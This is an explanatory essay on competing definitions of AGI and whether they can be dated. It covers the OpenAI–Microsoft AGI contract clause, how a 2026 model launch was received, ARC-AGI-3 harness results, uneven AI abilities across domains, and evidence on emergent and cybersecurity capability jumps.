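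François Chollet, who designs reasoning tests for AI, objects to measuring skills at all. Enough training data can give a model almost any particular skill, so he judges intelligence by how little experience a system needs to learn a new one. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues judged in *ARC Prize 2025* (January 2026) that the reasoning of frontier models still depended on how well their training had covered the subject. After testing Astra in September, the foundation saw a step change in ability but declined to call the model AGI. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and moved his AGI forecast earlier.

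So no model with a published verdict clearly meets any of the four definitions. A machine could also meet one definition and fail another. One with the mind of a good graduate would pass the test of Hendrycks and colleagues, who say they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI. But it would fail the charter's test, because it would not outperform dentists, tax lawyers and structural engineers at their own jobs. Another machine might do most office work superbly after training on millions of examples, yet be unable to learn an unfamiliar card game in an afternoon. It could satisfy the charter and fail Chollet's test.

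### Is AGI a milestone?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that a better definition would not solve the problem. They argued in 2025, when some commentators were calling OpenAI's o3 model AGI, that AGI is not a milestone. They contrasted it with the first nuclear weapon, which was a milestone because its explosion left no doubt that it worked and because it changed the world at once, helping to end a war and reordering relations between states. They expect that AGI's arrival will be open to doubt and that its effects will not be immediate.

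They argue that AGI would not have an immediate effect because AI changes an economy only as people put it to use. Companies have to build products around it, retrain their staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to write rules for it. This took decades with electricity and computers. Some obstacles would remain however capable a model was. For example, it could not take over a medical researcher's job unless people let it run experiments on patients.

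They reason about danger in the same way. A system's capability is what it can do when someone gives it a task. Its power is what people let it affect, such as bank accounts, laboratories or weapons. They think people who fear that AI will become uncontrollable at some level of capability are confusing capability with power.

AGI is hard to recognise because people care about its effects, but on the day a model comes out they can examine only the model. Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a fault in each. A definition based on effects, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, describes the state of the world, so no laboratory can test a model against it. A definition based on humanlike understanding requires knowledge of a system's inner workings that nobody has. A definition based on behaviour relies on benchmarks, and developers can train a model to do well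 on a benchmark without making it much more useful. People will therefore be able to say which system was AGI only in retrospect, once its effects have had time to appear.

The difficulty of dating AGI does not rule out a race to it, because a contest can have a finish that nobody notices at the time. Suppose two companies compete for a market, and one spring the larger becomes so big that the other can never recover. Both might learn this only years later from their accounts, yet the order in which they grew would have decided the outcome. Their claim that AGI's effects will be slow is a greater problem for the idea of a race. If nothing much happens on the day AGI arrives, rivals have time to build it too before there is a prize to collect.

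The argument about slow effects is weakest where a developer doesn't need anyone else to adopt its AI. A company that built an AI capable of doing its research could start using it immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this kind of self-improvement might be possible and that it would be wise to watch for early signs of it. But they say AGI would be the wrong thing to watch for, since a system could count as AGI and be far from improving itself, or the other way round.

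### Naming a threshold instead

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, also wants to retire the term, but she thinks some milestones are worth naming. She compares AGI to a cloud, which is a good landmark from a distance. Twenty years ago, "AGI" was a good enough word for AI far beyond the narrow systems of the time. Today's models are inside the cloud, because they meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. Serious people declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still said it was a decade or more away. The definitions might all have been met at about the same time if abilities had grown evenly, from those of a mouse to those of a chimpanzee to those of a person.

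Toner's advice to anyone who expects AGI to transform everything is to name the particular ability that would do it, and to explain how. She offers four candidates. One can judge them by the two properties of the nuclear test, whether people could tell that it had happened and whether the effects would be immediate:

| Threshold | Could people tell? | Would it matter at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | The developer could, by looking at what its researchers still had to do | Yes, if research then sped up a great deal |
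| AI as adaptable as humans | Only roughly, because a test can sample only some new tasks | Mostly as employers adopted it |
| AI that no longer needs people for energy, chips or anything else | Yes, since machines would have to be running power plants and chip factories | Yes, but people would see it coming for years |
| AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration | No, because nobody has an agreed test | Yes, morally, even if nobody noticed |

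The second threshold is close to Chollet's definition of AGI and has the same problem of deciding how many new skills are enough. The fourth is harder to detect than AGI. So choosing a specific threshold does not guarantee a clear date, but it lets people know what they are arguing about and what they might do if the threshold were reached. A developer can prepare for the automation of its own research, whereas almost any response to "AGI", including none, could be appropriate.

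*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) takes the same approach with a shorter list, limited to dangerous abilities: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research. It argues that such abilities will not all emerge together, so AGI has "no clear finish line", and that an AI system could threaten national security even if it could not fold clothes or drive a car.

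Cyberattacks are a good test of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because the harm does not have to wait for the economy to reorganise. One person with access to a model that can break into well-defended computers could do damage immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor could rightly reply that access is a kind of power that people can withhold, but a company can withhold it only if it knows that the model has this ability, so it still needs a threshold and a test.

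Toner's list may be more useful than the concept of AGI to someone who believes developers are racing. It replaces one vague milestone with several more precise ones, and a developer could in principle reach any of them first.

### What happened to the AGI clause

For nearly seven years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest backer, had a clause that depended on the arrival of AGI. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) traced the clause's wording from one announcement to the next in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

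The first version dates from July 2019, when Microsoft was investing a billion dollars in OpenAI. OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The deal would not cover AGI itself. OpenAI's public definition of AGI at the time was the one in its charter, which is too vague to be much use in a contract.

The technology news site The Information reported in December 2024 that an agreement from the previous year defined AGI more precisely, as systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion in all. But this definition measures commercial success, which is a poor guide to intelligence. A popular chatbot full of advertisements might meet it, while competition might keep prices too low for a machine more brilliant than any scientist to do so. The definition was also still somewhat vague,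 because the systems only had to be able to generate the profits, not to have actually earned them.

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could declare that AGI had arrived, and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. AGI would limit what Microsoft could claim from OpenAI, so OpenAI had a motive to declare it early and Microsoft had an equally good motive never to agree that it had arrived.

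On October 28, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it and Microsoft had agreed to have an independent panel of experts verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI, and its cloud service, Azure, would keep the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers for the same period. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products, however, would run through 2032 whether or not AGI came before then.

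In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for establishing it were unchanged. The agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 dropped both, and the word AGI does not appear in the announcement. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud company.

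Two companies spent years trying to write AGI into a contract. They tried using a sum of money as the test, then an expert panel's judgment, before settling on dates. These changes don't prove that the task was impossible, because businesses often sign contracts with vague terms. Merger agreements, for example, often let a buyer withdraw after a "material adverse" change in the target company, and judges decide what that means when the parties disagree. An expert panel might have handled AGI in much the same way, but the companies dropped the clause before the panel had to rule on a declaration.

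Commercial motives explain much of the change in April. Amazon had said that it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft had signaled that it might dispute OpenAI's deal with Amazon's cloud business (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI needed to be able to sell through Amazon without first announcing AGI. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue and secured payments from OpenAI that a declaration of AGI could not end early. According to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, those payments stayed at 20% of OpenAI's revenue. *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) counts this as at least the third revision of the contract since the start of 2025, so the companies were renegotiating much more than the AGI terms. OpenAI was also about to file for a stock market listing, and investors would have had trouble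 valuing a company whose obligations depended on a panel's opinion about whether AGI had arrived.

The history is better evidence about incentives than about how to define AGI. While the clause was in force, the people best placed to recognise AGI had billions of dollars at stake in whether it had arrived.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Four months after the clause ended, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, introduced GPT-6 Astra to reporters. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He thought that people looking back in a couple of years would date AGI's creation to "about this time", and perhaps to "about this model". This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, since he expected others to date AGI afterwards and spoke of an era,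 which doesn't begin on a particular day.

Fortune (2026) reported that Brockman, OpenAI's president, linked the new era to computer use, which means operating a computer as a person does. Anthropic had offered an early version of this in 2024. OpenAI itself was more careful. Its official account listed test results at the launch and did not use the term AGI, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

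On Sunday, September 6, Jensen Huang wrote on X, "AGI has arrived." Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra. By Roytburg's count he had declared it twice before, but this time he did not qualify the claim. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* gives another definition that he and Nvidia have used, passing professional exams in many fields with top marks. He mentioned neither definition in his post.

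Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and Huang wrote in his post that 400,000 more Nvidia chips were on the way. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. The Crusoe head had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Their financial interest is a reason to look for evidence elsewhere, though it doesn't make them wrong.

Forrester, a consultancy with less at stake, agreed with them in a sense. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* divides AGI into four stages and puts Astra at the first, in which a system works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, although "general" usually means able to work across many domains.

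### One model, two scores

The most impressive result at the launch was Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the latest of the ARC Prize Foundation's tests. The test consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore each game to work out its rules and goal, and then reach the goal. People can solve all of the games, but earlier AI models had done very badly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

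ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of results for the new model. They differ in the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write for itself. In the other, the "provider adapter", it also keeps its own hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it compresses long conversations so that it can go on using them. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

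| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9% score. A footnote says that OpenAI's setup changes two settings to better match real-world use, and that the changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The Next Web published a more critical article, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That title goes too far, because the provider adapter contains no knowledge of the games and only lets the model build on its earlier thinking. Astra did better on its lowest setting with that thinking available than on its highest setting without it. A person who forgot everything between turns except a page of notes would probably struggle with these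 games too, and the people who took the test had their memories.

The higher score is a better guide to what a customer gets, but the lower one is better for comparing companies because every model faces the same conditions. On the lower score, Astra was still far ahead of Claude Opus 5 (30.2%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (7.8%).

ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and recorded how many actions they needed. With the provider adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. Chollet considers this kind of efficiency central to intelligence, so by his measure Astra learned these games better than ordinary people did.

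ARC Prize nevertheless wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had already said, when it launched ARC-AGI-3, that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, whereas the foundation's definition of AGI requires a system to learn any skill that a human can. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where Astra still failed more than a third of the test.

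Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was also impressed. He had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and Astra had written compact ones for itself as it played. But he thought the key question was how robust this ability is, and he suspected that Astra would have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

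Investors hardly treated the arrival of AGI as an event. When markets opened on the Tuesday after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell 2%. Shares in CoreWeave, a cloud company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%, but the analyst Gil Luria attributed such gains to OpenAI having the best model again for the first time in about a year.

Share prices are a poor test, since they might already have reflected AGI. Halperin prefers real interest rates, the return on government bonds after inflation. If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so rates should rise. As a rule of thumb, he says each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real rates. If investors believed in the growth of 5% or 10% or more that some AI executives predict, real rates would be near 10%, whether the news was fresh or old, but they were far lower.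 Roytburg also reports that the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term Treasury yields have fallen by more than a tenth of a percentage point, on average, around major model releases. Halperin reads this as a sign of disappointment. Investors can be wrong, but as a group they were not expecting an AGI moment.

A narrower threshold did affect the same launch. Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model reaches the "critical" level for cybersecurity if it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. When OpenAI determined that Astra might reach that level, it slowed the release to add safety tests and then limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios. OpenAI wrote this threshold and judged for itself whether Astra had crossed it, so it had some of the freedom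 it once had to declare AGI. But it had tied the threshold to a specific danger and decided in advance that crossing it would call for precautions.

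## Whether abilities arrive together or one domain at a time

The model whose hacking ability alarmed OpenAI in September 2026 scored only 41% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. People who expect AGI to arrive piecemeal consider this unevenness normal. They expect AI to pass skilled people in different domains over many years, with no single milestone mattering much more than the others.

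The rival thesis is that a single general ability underlies performance at every task, so a model that is better at mathematics will usually be better at bookkeeping too, and for the same reason. The leading company would then lead in every domain, and its competitors would have only one order of arrival to care about. If abilities are separate, each kind of work is its own contest, and different companies can win them.

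The two theses conflict less than they seem to. If one general ability underlies performance in every domain, but bookkeeping needs more of it than mathematics does, AI would still overtake mathematicians years before it overtook bookkeepers. So a general ability would not guarantee that AGI arrives at one moment. It would only rule out the stronger piecemeal claim that abilities have separate causes and a developer has to work on each one individually.

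### Drexler's services

Much of the writing about very advanced AI before 2019 described a single agent that would rewrite itself to become more intelligent. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, started instead from the translation, image recognition, speech recognition and search that companies were selling as separate services.

Drexler expected companies to keep adding AI services until together they covered almost everything people do. One of these services would develop new services, so somebody who needed a job done that no existing system could do would ask for a new one. The whole collection would then be as flexible as an AGI, though no single part would be one. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services".

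His argument separates the ability to learn from competence. A child may be able to learn any language without yet speaking Finnish. Likewise, a system with a perfectly general learning algorithm would be competent only at what somebody had used the time, data and computing power to teach it. Wide knowledge doesn't imply wide ability either. A translation system might need considerable knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology to translate well, and still only translate.

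Drexler thought piecemeal progress could be fast, because AI research is itself a collection of tasks that AI can take over one at a time, and each task it takes over speeds up work on the others. He thought this was a more direct route to an intelligence explosion than a self-improving agent.

*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, presents his ideas as important but questions many of his conclusions. Later products fit his account only partly. Claude and ChatGPT can each translate a letter, fix a program and explain a tax form, whereas Drexler pictured broad systems that coordinate narrower ones. But much as he described, developers still build a model in one process and sell the finished product, which learns little from its customers' work.

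### How uneven the models are

Researchers call a model "jagged" if it is far better than people at some tasks and worse than them at others that look no harder. OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's scores beside those of GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor:

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OpenScore String Quartets | Transcribing printed music | 0.19 | 0.84 |
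| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Operating a computer | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% |

The range in Astra's scores, from 41% to 98%, is weaker evidence of uneven ability than it appears, because test writers choose how hard to make each test. If experienced office workers also scored 41% on AutomationBench, Astra's score there would not be a sign of weakness.

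Changes from one model to the next are more informative because each compares two models on the same test. Astra got most of a printed string quartet right, after Sol had got most of it wrong. But Astra barely improved on Sol in the life sciences, even though LifeSciBench scores were far enough below 100% to leave plenty of room for a rise.

A fairer measure of jaggedness compares models with people. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended this method from its own software tasks to benchmarks in other fields. In early 2025 the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in programming, contest mathematics and science questions. On tests of computer use, their horizons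 were 40 to 100 times shorter, at a minute or two.

However, the computer-use horizon was growing about as fast as the others, so METR put computer use about two years behind the intellectual subjects. A factor of 50 is between five and six doublings, which take a little under two years at four months each.

Driving improved more slowly than programming. METR estimated that the horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every 20 months. Over five years, a horizon that doubles every 4 months grows about 33,000-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows eightfold. If those rates persisted, the number of years by which driving trails programming would keep growing.

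These estimates are noisy. METR had to guess how long people would take on many of the benchmarks, and the computer-use result may partly reflect inaccurate clicking. OSWorld, the paper that introduced one of the tests, found that 75% of the failures it examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks, so a model could understand a task and still fail it by clicking in the wrong place. Models' accuracy has since improved. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right spot on a screen, Astra scored 93% and Sol 77%.

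Even for software, the estimates have wide margins of error. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to more than 20. A 20% difference between two models therefore means very little, but a fifty-fold difference between two domains is harder to dismiss. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* predicts differences of several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Some of the largest differences may be in work that nobody has measured this way. METR's 2025 comparison notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, hardly feature in the benchmarks.

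AI abilities are also uneven within a single occupation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) examines how its researchers use coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that between August and mid-October the agents succeeded without human help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users. The researchers chose what to delegate, so they may have handed over easy monitoring jobs and hard coding jobs. Still, a company hoping to automate AI research has to automate both kinds of work.

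### Scores that rise together

Although models are uneven in their abilities, those that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73 overall, 0.79 when they tested the same subject, and 0.68 when they tested different subjects. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a programming test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

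Other researchers have measured how much of the difference between models a single number per model can capture. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found 79% for twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports about half for a set that included vision and game-playing tests. Psychologists find a similar pattern in people and call the common factor "general intelligence".

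Epoch AI summarises each model's capabilities in a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, reports that this number predicts scores well overall, but that some models specialise and do better in one domain than their number predicts.

Scores on different tests agree partly because models improve over time. A 2026 model has more data, more computing power and better training methods than a 2023 model, and will beat it at almost anything. Epoch AI warns that this inflates correlations on benchmarks that span many years. Zhu found that release date accounts for about half the variation in the main factor. After he removed the effect of release date from every score, the main factor's share of what the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This estimate is rough because he had only 96 model versions with complete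 scores, and the real drop could be anywhere from zero to 33 percentage points.

Zhu also predicted scores on each of the four work-related tests from the other eleven tests. A single average of the other tests accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. The gain was statistically reliable with the best-fitting prediction methods but disappeared with a different family of methods that fitted worse. These results suggest that a general factor explains most of the variation in scores, and that there is some further structure a single average doesn't capture.

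### How both findings can be true

A small invented example shows that scores can agree almost perfectly even when every model's abilities are uneven. The last column gives a skilled person's score.

| Test | 2024 model | 2025 model | 2026 model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40 | 65 | 90 | 60 |
| Programming | 30 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| Office work | 10 | 25 | 40 | 90 |

The models rank in the same order on all three tests, with even steps between them, so the correlation between any two tests is exactly 1. A single general factor would explain all the differences between these models. But the 2026 model is far better than the person at mathematics, slightly better at programming and less than half as good at office work. AI passed the person in mathematics in 2025 and in programming in 2026. At 15 points a year, it will pass the person in office work in 2030.

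The correlations don't use the last column, so they can't show jaggedness. Calculating a correlation involves subtracting each test's average score and dividing by the spread of its scores, which removes any information about how hard the test is for models. Studies of the general factor compare models with one another, whereas claims about jaggedness compare models with people.

Now suppose a competitor also releases a model in 2026, and it scores 80 in mathematics and 55 in office work. It is worse than the other 2026 model at mathematics but better at office work. Real models also differ in this way. In OpenAI's own figures, Astra beats Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4 by 98% to 88%, but loses to it on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions, by 57% to 65%. The general factor separates old models from new ones very well, but companies in a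 race have to beat models released around the same time, and the factor is a weaker guide to which of those is better in a given domain.

### One ability, or many that somebody paid for

Models' scores can share a general factor even if the models have no general ability. Epoch AI's essay on "Claudiness" describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies all the tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything at once. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but models improve at all of them together because customers want models that do many things and developers work on each ability separately.

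There are precedents for abilities arriving together and for their arriving one domain at a time. AlphaGo was superhuman only at Go, as one would expect if abilities arrive separately. Early large language models, however, learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text and then beat specialised programs at many different language tasks.

The essay is named after a second, weaker pattern that remained after Epoch AI accounted for the general factor. Some models were good at long practical computer tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five that fitted this pattern best were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models were not exceptional at mathematics, where it had made no similar effort. Epoch AI treats this as only slight evidence for the contingent world, because the pattern is of borderline statistical significance.

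Astra's launch provided some evidence for both views. OpenAI says it gave the model "targeted training for professional environments", and Astra's score on AutomationBench more than doubled, which looks like a result of that training. Epoch AI had suggested testing the deep view with a benchmark unlike anything in a model's training data, and the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 come fairly close. ARC Prize reports that Astra kept track of the games in a shorthand of its own, which is hard to explain as a collection of separately trained skills. But outsiders don't know how much Astra had practiced similar games.

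Most plausibly, better models improve somewhat at nearly everything, and developers add larger gains in the domains where they pay for specialised training. To the extent that gains depend on this spending, a developer can choose which domains to compete in, and its general progress depends on investors continuing to fund each one.

### Why mathematics went early

Developers now improve models partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, a computer marks the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This works best when attempts take little time and money, marking is quick and reliable, and there are plenty of problems. A model can try ten thousand algebra problems within hours, but nobody will let it learn nursing by trial and error on patients. A company training a model to manage people would have to wait months to find out whether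 a decision was good.

METR also points out that benchmark tasks nearly always take few resources to run and score, so developers can easily train models to do better at them. Benchmarks may therefore make AI look more capable, and its progress more even, than it is in work that takes many resources to practise and is hard to mark.

Mathematics suits this kind of training unusually well. Many problems have a single correct answer, and a computer can check a whole proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, so the computer doesn't have to judge whether the argument is convincing.

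In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That was enough for a silver medal, but people had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems, a gold-medal score. They worked in ordinary language and within the students' time limit.

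Research-level problems took a little longer. When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, the leading models solved under 2% of it. By September 2026, Astra had solved nearly all of the hardest tier. The test changed in between, so old and new scores aren't directly comparable. Epoch AI found an error rate of 40% in the first version of that tier, which means even a flawless mathematician might have scored only about 60% on it.

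Models also began to prove new results. For more than a decade, the best proven result on gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann reduced this number to 240, and then Astra helped reduce it to 186. On October 6, OpenAI released a large batch of results from an internal model. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised fourteen of the manuscripts and withdrew three others the next day, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it.

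AI went from a silver medal in a school mathematics contest to Astra's new theorems about prime numbers in about 26 months. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AGI's arrival to be open to doubt, whereas a theorem can be dated, and there is little doubt that it is true once mathematicians have checked the proof. But unlike the first nuclear weapon, these theorems did not change the world at once, and AI did not master other kinds of work at the same time. The best mathematics models of that autumn still failed at much ordinary professional work.

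Abilities also arrived in sequence within mathematics. AI systems solved contest problems before research problems, and they answered other people's questions before they proved new theorems. Choosing which questions are worth asking is harder to grade than any of these, so one would expect it to come later.

### Sudden jumps and the scoring rule

Researchers had earlier disputed whether new abilities appear suddenly even within one kind of task. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models scored no better than chance but larger ones did well. They called these abilities "emergent", and many readers were worried because if an ability could appear without warning, a dangerous one could too.

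Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied a year later in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring rule. On many of these tasks, a model got credit only if its whole answer was right.

Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. Its chance of getting everything right is that probability multiplied by itself ten times:

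| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The same model's scores improve steadily if it gets marks for each step, but if it gets marks only for perfect answers, they show almost no improvement until the model reaches about 70%, and then rise rapidly.

Schaeffer and his colleagues were largely right about where the jumps came from, so researchers can often predict success on an all-or-nothing task by scoring its parts. *Observational Scaling Laws*, a 2024 paper by Yangjun Ruan and colleagues, placed about a hundred public models on a few general scales of ability and found that several supposedly emergent abilities rose along smooth curves, predictable from weaker models. Epoch AI now fits a curve of this kind to each benchmark in its index. Where the curve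 is steep, a small gain in general ability produces a large gain in score.

Partial credit shows how a model is progressing, but the jumps still matter because people often need a completely correct answer. An accountant's spreadsheet that is 90% right, for example, may still have the wrong total. There is also no natural scale for deciding whether ability "really" jumped. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the example of a mathematics test, where someone who scores 6 out of 10 is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores 4. A small increase in score can reflect a large increase in ability, or the reverse.

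In practice, developers and regulators care about whether anyone has warning before a new ability appears. By 2026, the need for warning had become more pressing in cybersecurity than in arithmetic.

### Was hacking ability a jump within one domain?

OpenAI tested Astra on several cybersecurity benchmarks without the safeguards it applies to the public version. Raw percentages make the gains hard to compare, because a rise from 5% to 10% is a different achievement from a rise from 90% to 95%. The last column below therefore uses the odds of success, which are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. It treats each score as a success rate and shows how many times higher Astra's odds were than Sol's.

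| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing attacks on recently found flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% | 11.0 |
| Working out what a program does without its source code | 55.9% | 88.0% | 5.8 |
| ExploitGym (attacks on known flaws) | 30.3% | 42.4% | 1.7 |
| SEC-Bench Pro (security tasks) | 79.1% | 85.4% | 1.5 |

The largest gain was on a test that OpenAI built from software flaws of the previous three months. OpenAI used recent flaws because models might have read about older ones during training, so this gain is the least likely to come from memory. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate assessments, experts found that it could use such flaws to break into well-protected web browsers.

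Meanwhile, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many benchmarks, barely changed, with Sol at 60.9 and Astra at 61.2. Zhu's twelve benchmarks come from the same leaderboard, and none is devoted to cybersecurity. So even a real general factor can fail to provide warning of a dangerous ability if the tests behind it don't measure that ability.

Astra also improved sharply outside cybersecurity. On the same measure, its odds rose about sixfold on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific computing, and about eightfold on FrontierMath Tier 4, though its score there is so close to perfect that a few problems make a large difference. Its odds hardly rose on DeepSWE. Within cybersecurity, its gains on ExploitGym and SEC-Bench Pro were modest. Astra therefore made large gains at several particular skills, two of which happened to be useful for breaking into computers, rather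 than across cybersecurity as a whole.

It is uncertain whether even those skills improved suddenly. For attacks on recent flaws, OpenAI published scores for only two models, which is too few to tell a jump from a steep but steady climb. The scoring rule may also exaggerate the change, because an attack that fails at its last step gets no credit. If such an attack took ten equally difficult steps, its success rate would rise from 5.5% to 39% if the success rate of each step rose only from about 75% to about 91%.

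That would make the rise easier to forecast for a company measuring the steps. It would make little difference to a computer's owner, because an attack does harm only once it is complete.

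## How long a lead lasts

GPT-6 Astra's skill at breaking into computers may have given OpenAI a short lead. About seven weeks after Astra's release, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had matched it on a collection of cybersecurity tests. Outsiders can measure how long leads have lasted, but nobody knows how long a developer would need to stay ahead to win a race to AGI.

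### Turning a score into months

Benchmark scores don't directly show the length of a lead in time. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on more than 50 benchmarks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. Judging how long a lead a three-point gap represents requires knowing how fast the best models are improving.

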